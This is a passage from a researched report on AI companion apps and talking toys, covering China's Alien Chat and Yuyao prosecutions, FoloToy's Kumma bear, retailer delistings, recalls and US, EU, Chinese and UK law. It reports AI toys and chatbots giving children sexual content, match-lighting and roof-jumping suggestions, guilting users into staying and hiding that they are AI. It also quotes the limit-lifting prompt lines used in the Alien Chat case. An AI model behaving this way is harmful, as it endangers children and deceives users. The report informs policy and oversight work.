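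Adult users' chat histories will move to the buyer with the platform. The company says it will not transfer any accounts or data belonging to users under 18. That excludes the minors it has identified, but if a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age checks missed them, their data would presumably be transferred too.

The buyer will also control the characters' rules. In the announcement, it commits to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards but does not list them. A character that someone has talked to for two years could behave differently under the new owner.

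### Alien Chat and the prompt that removed the limits

A Shanghai court sent two people to prison over a companion app whose system prompt they had rewritten. They launched the app, Alien Chat, in May 2023, built it on a language model from abroad, and marketed it to young people for intimacy and emotional support. Users reported it, and police detained the pair in April 2024. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that by then the app had more than 116,000 users, including 24,000 who paid, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees.

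In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years and the other to 18 months. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, quotes two phrases that the court found in their prompts: "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers' review process covered the characters' background stories but not the conversations. They had also skipped the security assessment and registration that Chinese rules require.

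The court reasoned that the model would not have kept producing obscene content without the defendants' repeated changes to the prompt. It found that these were meant to help sexual conversations run more smoothly, not to improve the app's performance. Citing China's 2023 measures on generative AI, it also held that a service provider bears a producer's responsibility for what the AI generates.

Defense lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang disputed nearly every step. He told the South China Morning Post, in *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), that his client had wanted a livelier and more emotionally satisfying companion, that foreign models at the time easily produced sexual replies anyway, and that users had steered private chats in that direction. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a line he himself quoted from the prompt, according to which "explicit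 sexual content" was to be expected. Law professor Yan Erpeng raised a better objection. If the developers only supplied a tool, they at most helped users produce the material, and it seems odd to punish the helpers when nobody has charged the users.

Zhou also asked the appeal court for an experiment to test whether the same prompt would necessarily lead to pornographic content. That test would be too strict, since a prompt can make such content far more common without producing it every time. A fairer test would compare the same model's output with and without the disputed lines, as researchers have done with instructions to hide that a chatbot is an AI. The court instead heard an expert it had chosen in May 2026, mainly on whether large models have obvious flaws, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026).

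On December 3, 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court gave the final verdict, keeping both sentences but changing the offense to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. The history of the charges against the main defendant shows how unsure the authorities were about how to classify the act of rewriting a prompt (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*).

| Stage | Offense |
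|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain the defendant | Producing obscene material |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating it; illegal use of information networks |
| Police pass the case to prosecutors | Producing it; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors file charges | Disseminating it |
| First verdict | Producing it |
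| Final verdict | Producing and disseminating it |

Press reports of the final verdict do not give the court's reasons. The addition of "disseminating" is surprising, because the lower court had accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the characteristics of dissemination. The appeal judges may have considered that the app was open to the public, or that the developers promoted characters through popularity rankings and rewarded the people who wrote them.

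### Whether responsibility follows the prompt

Before the final verdict, Lin and colleagues concluded from the first verdict that legal responsibility "flows to whoever controls the system prompt". A second Chinese case gives this some support. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang, convicted a former game company programmer and five others who had rewritten a model's system prompt, set up characters and sold users sexual text and images. The six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed. They had argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. According to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantive control over the output and had directly caused it.

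Substantive control is broader than control of the prompt. The Yuyao defendants also designed the characters and developed the image feature, and the Shanghai court held the lack of conversation review against the developers. Both cases concerned people who deliberately removed a model's limits to make money from content that is illegal in China, so they offer little guidance on a toy company that forgot to write a rule about matches. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion confirming that people who commit crimes by using AI to make, sell or spread obscene material are liable. *大厂程序员利用AI模型制作淫秽物品牟利 被处有期徒刑* (张, 2026) summarizes the opinion in terms that could apply to someone who never wrote or edited a prompt.

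In the clearest counterexample, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal didn't know whether the chatbot had a prompt or who had written it. Lin and colleagues are right that a prompt can be strong evidence of what a company intended, but a company that buys a finished chatbot and never reads its instructions can't assume that responsibility stays with the supplier.

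### What incident counts measure

These cases show that such failures are possible and how a court reasoned about them, but not how often they happen. Moffatt pursued a claim worth about C$650, which many customers would have dropped. The one-dollar car became famous because it was funny. A companion app's worst conversations usually stay private unless a relative, a tester or the police read them.

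Databases of AI incidents have the same problem, because they depend largely on press coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and adds AI-written summaries. It lists the Alien Chat case in a January entry, *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), and again in a May entry, *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026), which combines it with the sale of AI tools and tutorials for making pornography. A tally of entries would therefore include the case twice and leave out customers who gave up after getting a wrong answer about a refund.

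The Alien Chat investigators drew a random sample of 150 paying users, and examiners classed 3,618 of the 12,495 segments in their conversations (29%) as obscene. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports that the obscene segments involved 141 of the 150 users. Many of these users may have been paying for sexual content, so the 29% figure doesn't describe the app's 92,000 nonpaying users or the users of other companion apps.

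## How AI products are suspended, delisted and recalled

A company can take an AI product off the market in a day, without waiting for proof that it has harmed anyone, whereas Jake Moffatt waited about 15 months for a tribunal to order Air Canada to pay him. News reports often call such a removal a recall, whoever does it. *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP report published by eNCA, describes FoloToy's Kumma bear as "recalled", although FoloToy had only paused sales.

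A recall is a formal action to fix, replace or refund units already sold. A regulator orders the recall, or the company reports it to a regulator. Delisting only stops a retailer from selling the product, so the difference matters most to families that already own it.

### Who can act, and what happens to units already sold

| Action | Who takes it | Effect on new sales | Effect on units already sold |
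|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off access to a model | The lab | None, if the maker finds another model | The product stops answering or switches to another model |
| Pausing sales | The maker | Sales stop until the maker resumes them | None, unless the maker also changes the software |
| Delisting | The retailer | Sales stop at that store | None |
| Recall | A regulator, or the maker in agreement with one | Sales stop, usually until the maker has fixed the fault | Owners get a repair, a replacement or a refund |

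A toy built on a language model needs the model for every reply, so the lab that supplies it can silence every unit in use almost at once by cutting off access. Suppliers of parts for ordinary toys can't do this. But the lab can't repair the toy, and a child who talks to it every night would lose it without explanation. The maker may also restore the toy by connecting its server to another lab's model, and then the family might notice only that the toy's manner has changed.

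The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for toys and most household goods, publishes instructions for owners with each recall. CPSC's *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys Due to Risk of Serious Injury* concerns magnets that a child could swallow. It tells owners to stop using the toys immediately, take them away from children and contact the company for a full refund. The company asks for a photo of the toys in the trash.

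NYPIRG's *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (2025) notes that virtually all US recalls are voluntary and that CPSC does not automatically have the authority to order one. If a company refuses, the agency generally has to start a legal proceeding to force a recall.

Recalls also miss some units. CPSC's *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman's Letters* lists letters that the agency sent in October 2024 to eBay, Mercari and Nextdoor, where people sell used goods, about a recall of Fisher-Price baby swings. A talking toy is easier to reach than a swing because it contacts a server whenever it speaks. Its maker could fix it or switch it off even after it has been resold, without knowing where it is.

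### FoloToy's suspension and return

PIRG published its findings about Kumma on November 13, 2025. FoloToy soon told the group that it had temporarily suspended sales of all its products and begun a company-wide safety audit. Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended because of its sexually explicit* reports that the other toys, which included a panda, rabbits and a dancing cactus, all appeared to use the same OpenAI model as the bear. Pausing the whole range therefore made sense, because a fault in the model or in shared instructions would probably affect the other toys too.

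FoloToy presented the pause in sales as a sign of responsibility. According to MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice*, it pointed out that the other two companies in PIRG's report, Curio and Miko, had not suspended sales. But their toys had behaved much better than Kumma in the tests. At about the same time as the pause, OpenAI cut off FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors. Engadget suggests that this complicates FoloToy's explanation, since a toymaker that has lost its main model has less to sell.

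On November 25, FoloToy announced that it had begun restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". On November 27, two weeks after PIRG's report, AFP found the Kumma bear for sale on the company's website at its old price of $99 (Malay Mail, 2025).

A week is enough time to write new instructions and add a filter, but probably not to test them well, because Kumma's worst answers came in long conversations. PIRG's R.J. Cross said in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* that a week seemed "on the short side", but that the real question was whether the toys now performed better. FoloToy does not appear to have published any test results, and it apparently decided on its own that the bear was ready.

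AFP also reported, citing FoloToy's website, that Kumma now ran on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The claim is plausible, since FoloToy needed a replacement for OpenAI, but it rests on the company's word. Coze supports different models, so parents can't tell from the name alone which one the bear uses. If FoloToy switched models during the audit, it learned little about the bear it was about to sell from any tests on the old one.

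By March 2026, FoloToy was advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI maintained that it had not restored the company's access. Even a fully enforced ban applies only to the customer the lab has banned. FoloToy owners can connect their toys to a model service themselves, so an owner with a personal OpenAI account could presumably have kept using OpenAI's models throughout the ban.

After the ban, Futurism found other teddy bears on Amazon that sellers still claimed ran on ChatGPT or another OpenAI model. It took this as a sign that OpenAI was reacting to headlines rather than looking for misuse itself. The listings are weak evidence for that, because OpenAI allows other companies to make AI toys for children and those bears may have behaved well, but they were obvious products for OpenAI to check next.

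The sales pause did not help families who already owned a bear. FoloToy's new cloud-based safety rules may have reached their toys, but a parent who missed the news might not have known why the bear had changed or what it could have told a child before.

### Retailers' removals in late 2026

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's stopped selling toys such as the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny after PIRG and NBC News published new tests in November 2026 (Wingfield, 2026, *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*). All three stores and Target also pulled the Contixo Pixie-Paw, the plush cat that had described massacres, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). Another toymaker, Smile, withdrew some of its own toys because they gave inconsistent answers and switched languages without warning.

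These removals depended on someone else testing the toys. A store can act on such results quickly and defend its decision easily, but PIRG and NBC News tested only ten toys between them that month. In a March 2026 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, published by Senator Duckworth's office (2026), senators wrote that an Amazon search for "AI toys" returned over 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999. Many of those were probably not talking toys for children, since campaigners later counted only a little over 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. That was still far more than the testers had covered.

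On November 23, Fairplay, Alliance 4 Children, Set@16 and more than 150 other organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to remove all AI chatbot toys for children. Nine days later, Amazon announced that brands would need its approval to sell AI toys. Giella, citing Fairplay, reports that Amazon removed products from Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol, but Fairplay's Rachel Franz told her that "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks".

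The number of toys Amazon removed is uncertain. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Amazon removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified during testing. PIRG and NBC News tested only ten toys that month, so the figure may include separate listings of the same toy or products that nobody had tested.

Fairplay credits parents and activists with the change. The letter may well have helped, but Amazon had other reasons to act. Two sets of bad test results appeared just before Christmas. Sales bans also take effect in California and New York early in 2027, so Amazon would soon have had to block many of these sales anyway.

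Amazon removed Miko's products along with the panda that had explained how to light a match. Amazon says it is removing toys from brands it hasn't approved, so parents can't infer from a delisting alone that anyone has found a fault in the toy. Miko told Giella that PIRG's 2026 report "named Miko as a platform with the most consistent safety guardrails". That is the company's description, but PIRG did note improvements in the Miko 3 robot and found that parents could turn its chatbot off entirely.

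Miko also says it outperforms leading general-purpose models in its own child-safety tests. Even if true, this is an easy standard to meet, because labs did not design those models for children aged 5 to 10. Fairplay would probably object to the robot whatever the results. It wants retailers to stop selling AI toys because it believes children need human relationships and offline play, which better guardrails would not provide.

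Walmart requires certification for connected toys marketed to children, and told Giella that it may remove a listing or suspend a seller that breaks its rules. It is unclear whether the certification covers what a toy says or only matters such as batteries and data security. According to Franz, eBay had not taken the same action as Amazon by December 3. Shoppers can therefore still buy toys that Amazon has delisted on eBay, as well as on makers' own websites.

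Amazon left AI companions marketed to adults on sale, according to Fairplay. Adults can decide for themselves whether to buy a talking plush animal, but the exception could also let some children's toys return to sale. A seller could market a children's toy rabbit as a desk companion for adults without changing its software. This may be one of the loopholes that Franz wants Amazon to watch for.

An AI toy panda that a family has already bought can keep talking after Amazon removes the listing. Amazon knows which customers bought the toy and could easily write to tell them why it stopped selling it, but delisting a product doesn't require Amazon to do so.

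### What Amazon requires before approval

Amazon does not appear to have published its full criteria. TechSpot reports that approved toys must comply with privacy and design laws and have content filters, parental controls, and a way for parents to view and delete the data the company has stored about their child. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*, gives a similar list, based on what Amazon told Mashable, and adds that toys must offer an experience suitable for children and obtain parental consent where the law requires it.

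These criteria mostly concern which features a toy has, but a filter can fail, as the panda's did in long conversations. A stricter rule would set a result the toy must achieve, such as never explaining how to light a match in 200 hour-long conversations with testers. Amazon may use such a test but hasn't said so publicly. The reported criteria also don't specifically mention secrets or begging a child to stay, so a toy rabbit that sounds heartbroken at every goodbye might meet all of them, depending on what Amazon considers "suitable".

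TechSpot notes that Amazon screens AI toys in the same tier as fire extinguishers, car tires and life jackets. Depending on the product, sellers in this tier can qualify by buying extra liability insurance, having an outside laboratory test the goods, or testing them continually. Ongoing testing suits AI toys best because a toymaker can replace a toy's AI model overnight, while a life jacket that floats will normally still float months later.

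Amazon had already tightened its rules for ordinary toys in 2025, when a staff member, Michelle_Amazon, announced on its seller forum that all children's toys would require annual testing. Sellers complained about the fees, and one wrote that the rule would end sales of discontinued toys when a shop had only one or two left. A small AI toymaker could object similarly if Amazon required a new test after every prompt change. A reasonable compromise would be to test the toy with a short set of standard conversations after each prompt change and run a full test whenever the maker switches models.

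Franz wants Amazon to make the approval process transparent and to involve experts in child development. Publishing the criteria would also help toymakers, who could design toys to meet them before paying for production. Amazon could publish what it tests for but keep the exact questions secret, because revealing them might help a careless seller prepare for the test.

### Whether a regulator can recall a toy for what it says

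No product safety regulator appears to have formally recalled a toy for what its AI said. The closest precedents concern who could listen or speak through a device. In 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a connected doll, as a concealed listening device and told parents to disable it. In 2019, Icelandic authorities ordered a recall of a children's smartwatch because its weak security let strangers contact or locate the child. Both actions covered units already sold, and neither involved a physical defect such as a loose magnet.

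In January 2026, Senators Klobuchar, Cantwell and Markey urged the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission to protect children from the risks of AI in toys (*Klobuchar, Cantwell, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, Senator Klobuchar's office). The agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, replied on February 13 that it was neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026).

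Three days later, Feldman repeated this position at the toy industry's trade fair, saying that "CPSC is not a content regulator" (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He said the agency could act against AI toys that create an unreasonable risk of physical injury, but he excluded physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to the harm to make someone legally responsible for it.

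CPSC clearly has power over a toy whose battery burns a child. Its power is less clear if a child follows the panda's instructions and is burned by a match. The injury would be physical, but it would come from the match and the child's own action. Feldman would presumably treat the instructions as content. A parent could answer that a talking toy operates by talking, so the burn resulted from its operation.

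The statute leaves some room for that argument. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, without the word "physical". Feldman relies partly on past practice, saying the agency's mission "has always meant physical injury". A later chairman could read the law more broadly, though toymakers would probably challenge that in court. Congress could settle the question by amending the Act.

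Feldman also told the toymakers that CPSC's data showed no evidence that AI in toys had injured children, but the agency's injury data come largely from hospital emergency departments. A nurse treating a burn would record that a match caused it, but might never learn that an AI toy had explained how to strike the match. Feldman reminded manufacturers that they must tell the agency about reports of harm, but a toymaker may not know about such a case either.

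Feldman asked the industry to write its own standards. A new version of the industry's toy safety standard becomes mandatory when CPSC adopts it, so toymakers could in principle help write binding rules for AI toys. But Feldman wants standards "consistent with our statutory construction", which suggests that he would not adopt rules about secrets or sad goodbyes.

CPSC has several ways to remove dangerous toys from the market. Feldman counted a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, along with nearly 90,000 takedown notices to third-party sellers. Under his reading of the law, the agency could use these tools against an AI panda with a loose magnet but not against one that talks to a five-year-old about sex.

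### Vehicle recalls over software behavior

US vehicle regulators treat some software behavior as a defect. In February 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that had the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which still required a human driver's supervision. The software allowed a car to roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that this had caused. It agreed to the recall after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and disabled the behavior with a software update over the internet.

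Tesla had deliberately allowed its cars to do something illegal that many human drivers do. The regulator treated this as a safety defect, even though the software worked as Tesla intended. The leaked companion prompt that forbids ending a conversation also works as its author intended, but no regulator has the same clear power to call it a defect.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars could drive past a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing, when children might be crossing the road. Waymo had updated the software by November 17, but the school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording Waymo cars passing its buses after that. Federal transport safety investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026.

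A toymaker's problem is more like Waymo's than Tesla's. Tesla could switch off a feature it had deliberately added, whereas Waymo already wanted its cars to stop for school buses and had to make them do so more reliably. Similarly, a toymaker has to make a language model refuse to discuss matches, even in conversations the company hasn't foreseen. Waymo or a toymaker can install an update on every unit without fixing the fault.

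Vehicle regulators also have an easier standard to apply. US law defines vehicle safety partly by how a vehicle performs and whether it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, and traffic laws already require drivers to stop for school buses. Toymakers have no comparable rule for how a toy rabbit should answer a child who wants to keep a secret.

FoloToy's November 2025 response was technically similar to these recalls, since the company also sent new safety rules from its servers to toys that customers already owned. But Tesla and Waymo had to file public documents describing the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy, and the regulator could investigate if the remedy failed. FoloToy could describe its update in a social media post, without saying how many bears had received it or how it knew the new rules worked.

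## Laws on AI products and the gaps in their enforcement

The US product safety regulator considers what a toy says to be outside its authority, but from early 2027 California and New York will ban the sale of many AI toys. Other laws govern how an AI may behave, what it may record, and who pays when it harms someone. The table lists the main US and EU laws and who must comply with each.

| Law | What it governs | Who must comply | When it applies |
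|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 867 | Sale of toys with companion chatbots | Anyone who makes or sells the toy | January 1, 2027, to January 1, 2031 |
| New York's chatbot toy ban | Sale of toys with AI companions | Anyone who makes, distributes or sells the toy | From February 22, 2027, for five years |
| California's SB 243 | Behavior of companion chatbots | The deployer, or a lab that offers its own companion | Since January 2026 |
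| US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Data about children under 13 | The deployer that runs the online service | Since 2000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI that exploits vulnerable people | Any company that sells or uses the system, including a lab | Since February 2025 |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Safety of toys | The toymaker, with lesser duties for importers, shops and marketplaces | From August 2030 |
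| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm | The toymaker, the importer, suppliers of components and sometimes a marketplace | Products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

### Sales bans in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 on September 10, 2026. The law bans making, selling or holding for sale any toy that includes a companion chatbot, as well as offering one to a retailer. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as any physical product that a company designs, markets or makes for children under 16 to play with. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship across several conversations.

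The law exempts customer service and office bots, game characters that can talk only about their game, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. It has no exemption for education. According to *SB 867* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, the American Academy of Pediatrics in California told lawmakers that the bill would not prohibit educational technologies. That is true of a robot that only drills times tables, but the ban may well cover the Miko 3. Giella reports that Miko calls it an educational robot and also markets it as a "companion" that helps children express their feelings.

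Because an app is not a physical product, a company could still offer Clover the rabbit as a talking character on a tablet if it followed California's separate rules on companion chatbots.

New York's ban, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on November 24, covers toys for children aged 12 and under, in shops and online, as Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, reports. It borrows its definition of an "AI companion" from an earlier state law. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), the system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

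- retaining information from earlier conversations to personalize later ones
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

The word "and" joins the three behaviors, so a toy apparently has to do all of them before the ban applies. None of them concerns sex, knives or matches. A company could switch off the memory of a toy panda that lists ten places to look for knives, then argue that it is not an AI companion. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports that Hochul named inappropriate conversations first among her reasons for the ban, but the definition is about attachment. California's definition is looser, but it also depends on whether the toy can keep the child company.

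The two states enforce their bans differently. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. But the New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits this power to cases against an "operator", a business that operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. A shop could argue that it only sold the toy and is not an operator. The attorney general could answer that selling the toy counts as providing the companion, and a court may have to decide.

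California relies on private lawsuits. Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A parent who objects that a shop still sells AI bears, but hasn't been injured, probably can't sue. Terms like FoloToy's, which require individual arbitration, could also keep some cases out of court.

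Families may keep the toys they own. California bans possession only if the owner intends to sell or exchange the toy. But both bans, read literally, apply to any "person", so a parent in either state couldn't resell one of these toys at a yard sale.

In April 2026, Congressman Blake Moore introduced a similar federal ban that would also prohibit importing AI chatbot toys, according to his office's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026). A Maryland bill would have regulated AI toys without banning them, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, according to Retail Consumer Products Law. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that the Maryland bill died.

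### Rules on how companion chatbots behave

SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, applies to whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state, normally the deployer. The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. From July 2027, it must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

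A company that knows a user is a minor has further duties. It must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

These rules suit chatbots on a teenager's phone better than chatbots in toys. Common Sense Media described toys that limit free use to 30 hours a month. A child who spread those hours evenly would talk to the toy for an hour a day and never hear the reminder. FoloToy's Kumma, a plush bear, might not have broken the rule on sexual conduct, because it can't show sexual images and mostly described sexual practices without telling the user to try them.

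New York has a similar law. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701* (2026) requires the company to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts that users express. Under Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), the company must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. The company may give this notice in speech or in writing, but a four-year-old could not read a written notice, and a spoken one would contradict the toy rabbit's instruction never to mention that it is a computer program.

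In October 2026, New York went further by requiring companies to block certain features for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). Hughes reports that the law also covers features that make children emotionally dependent, push them toward self-harm or draw them into sexual conversations. These rules apply much more directly to how a product team writes a character. For example, a company that prints "new best friend" on the box of an AI product would be advertising a feature it must block for minors.

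Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that technology and business groups opposed the bill. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

At least ten states had enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar technology by June, according to The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026). One was Washington, whose HB 2225 requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI, according to The Toy Association's *AI in toys state and federal updates*. The law also restricts manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, such as fostering emotional attachment or encouraging isolation from family. California added limits on chatbot sessions in September, Lecher (2026) reports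 in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A company that sells the same companion nationwide now has to follow the strictest of these rules everywhere or change the system prompt from state to state.

### Children's data and the Federal Trade Commission

In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent for data about children under 13. For a talking toy, the toymaker usually has to obtain that consent. Under rules that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) revised in 2025, the toymaker also needs separate consent before sharing a child's data with others for purposes that are not integral to the service. The FTC counts training AI among those purposes, so a toymaker has to ask parents specifically for permission before letting a lab train on children's conversations.

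The FTC treats brief voice recordings more leniently. The Toy Association's *Statement on internet connected toys* praises the agency for letting toymakers record a request if they promptly delete the recording once the toy has recognized the request. This helps makers of toys that respond to requests like "play a song", but not a company like Curio, which keeps transcripts of whole conversations for up to 90 days.

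In September 2025, the FTC accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, of letting another Chinese company collect children's locations through its app without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the settlement suspended because the company could not pay. That month the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. None of the seven was a toymaker, and the FTC issued the orders without accusing any of them of breaking the law.

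The FTC can also act against deceptive advertising. In March 2026, two senators asked it to investigate whether Mattel and other companies deceptively market age-inappropriate toys, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). Mattel was an odd choice because its partnership with OpenAI had not produced a toy. The claim of deceptive marketing is stronger against a company that promises "No unsafe conversations" but sells a robot that suggests jumping from a roof.

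Privacy law places few limits on what an AI product says to its users. An AI toy could comply with every rule on consent and data storage and still explain to a five-year-old how to light a match.

### European rules on safety and liability

The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation requires toymakers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health, as well as physical and chemical dangers. Importers must check that the toymaker has done the required assessment. The regulation does not apply until August 2030.

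The AI Act already bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies if the AI seriously distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges. The ban probably doesn't cover a toy rabbit that sounds heartbroken at bedtime, because it is hard to show that one more conversation causes significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

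The revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to the small toymaker. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving the company was careless. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume either in some technically complex cases. Harm includes medically recognized damage to psychological health.

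The directive also covers faults that appear after the sale if the toymaker still controls the software. If an update made the toy rabbit start explaining how to use matches, the company could not defend itself by saying the rabbit was safe when it left the factory. A lab that supplied a defective model could be liable as a component maker. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the injured family can claim from the importer. A marketplace is liable only in limited cases, such as when it fails to identify a responsible company in time. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of service, so a clause like FoloToy's disclaimer of appropriateness would not protect them against such a claim.

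The new rules don't cover products put on the market before the deadline. Two identical toy bears could therefore come with different rights, depending on when the toymaker or importer first supplied each one.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules for human-like AI services place duties on the company that provides the service. The first draft, which the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor used AI for emotional companionship. It also barred companion services from obstructing a user who wants to leave, and required them to stop promptly when the user asked by button or keyword. Few laws elsewhere address a user's attempt to leave so directly. A ban on obstruction would clearly cover a chatbot that ignores a request to stop, but it is less clear whether it would cover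 one that hints it has something more to say before stopping.

The UK has no law specifically on AI toys. Its toy safety rules apply to makers, importers and distributors, and its Online Safety Act covers some chatbots but was written mainly for social media and search. In November 2026, 52 MPs and peers called on the government to act. A 2025 act, which extends to online marketplaces, already lets ministers make new product rules. J. Paul Wright of the campaign group Alliance 4 Children complained to Giella that the government has the power to act and has not used it.

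### Where enforcement falls short

Many sellers are abroad. Chinese goods make up a third of the consumer imports that CPSC, the US product safety regulator, oversees but more than three quarters of the violations it finds, according to Feldman, its acting chairman. That comparison partly reflects where inspectors look, and the violations involve physical faults, not what products say to users. Still, it shows that much of the enforcement work involves companies that a state attorney general would struggle to reach. A regulator that does reach a foreign seller may still collect nothing, as the Apitor settlement shows.

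Companies can also relabel toys for older users. A toy labeled 13+ may fall outside New York's ban but not California's, which extends to age 15. The label alone should not settle whether either ban applies, because California's definition includes how a company markets the toy, and the federal definition that New York borrows includes advertising as a factor. A 13+ label would therefore be a weak defense for a cuddly toy advertised with small children. A plush "desk companion" advertised only with adults would be harder to challenge.

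None of the laws described here gives buyers a general right to know which model a product runs on. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, but it could not confirm all the claims. If a model had a dangerous fault, regulators would have no register to identify the affected toys. Privacy notices sometimes help, as when Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but a company can call its supplier a "service provider" without naming it.

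A toy can change after it passes a test. FoloToy's bear was back on sale two weeks after PIRG's report, apparently running on a different company's platform. xAI edited one of its public Grok prompts three times in one week. SB 243 requires companies to have a self-harm procedure but doesn't require a new test when they switch models. The EU's liability rules cover later changes, but they help a family only after someone has been hurt.

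Few officials are available to check whether products comply with the law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had roughly 500 employees in 2024 to oversee about 15,000 kinds of product. California's toy ban adds no inspectors. Consumer groups and journalists do much of the testing, but they cover only a minority of the toys on sale.

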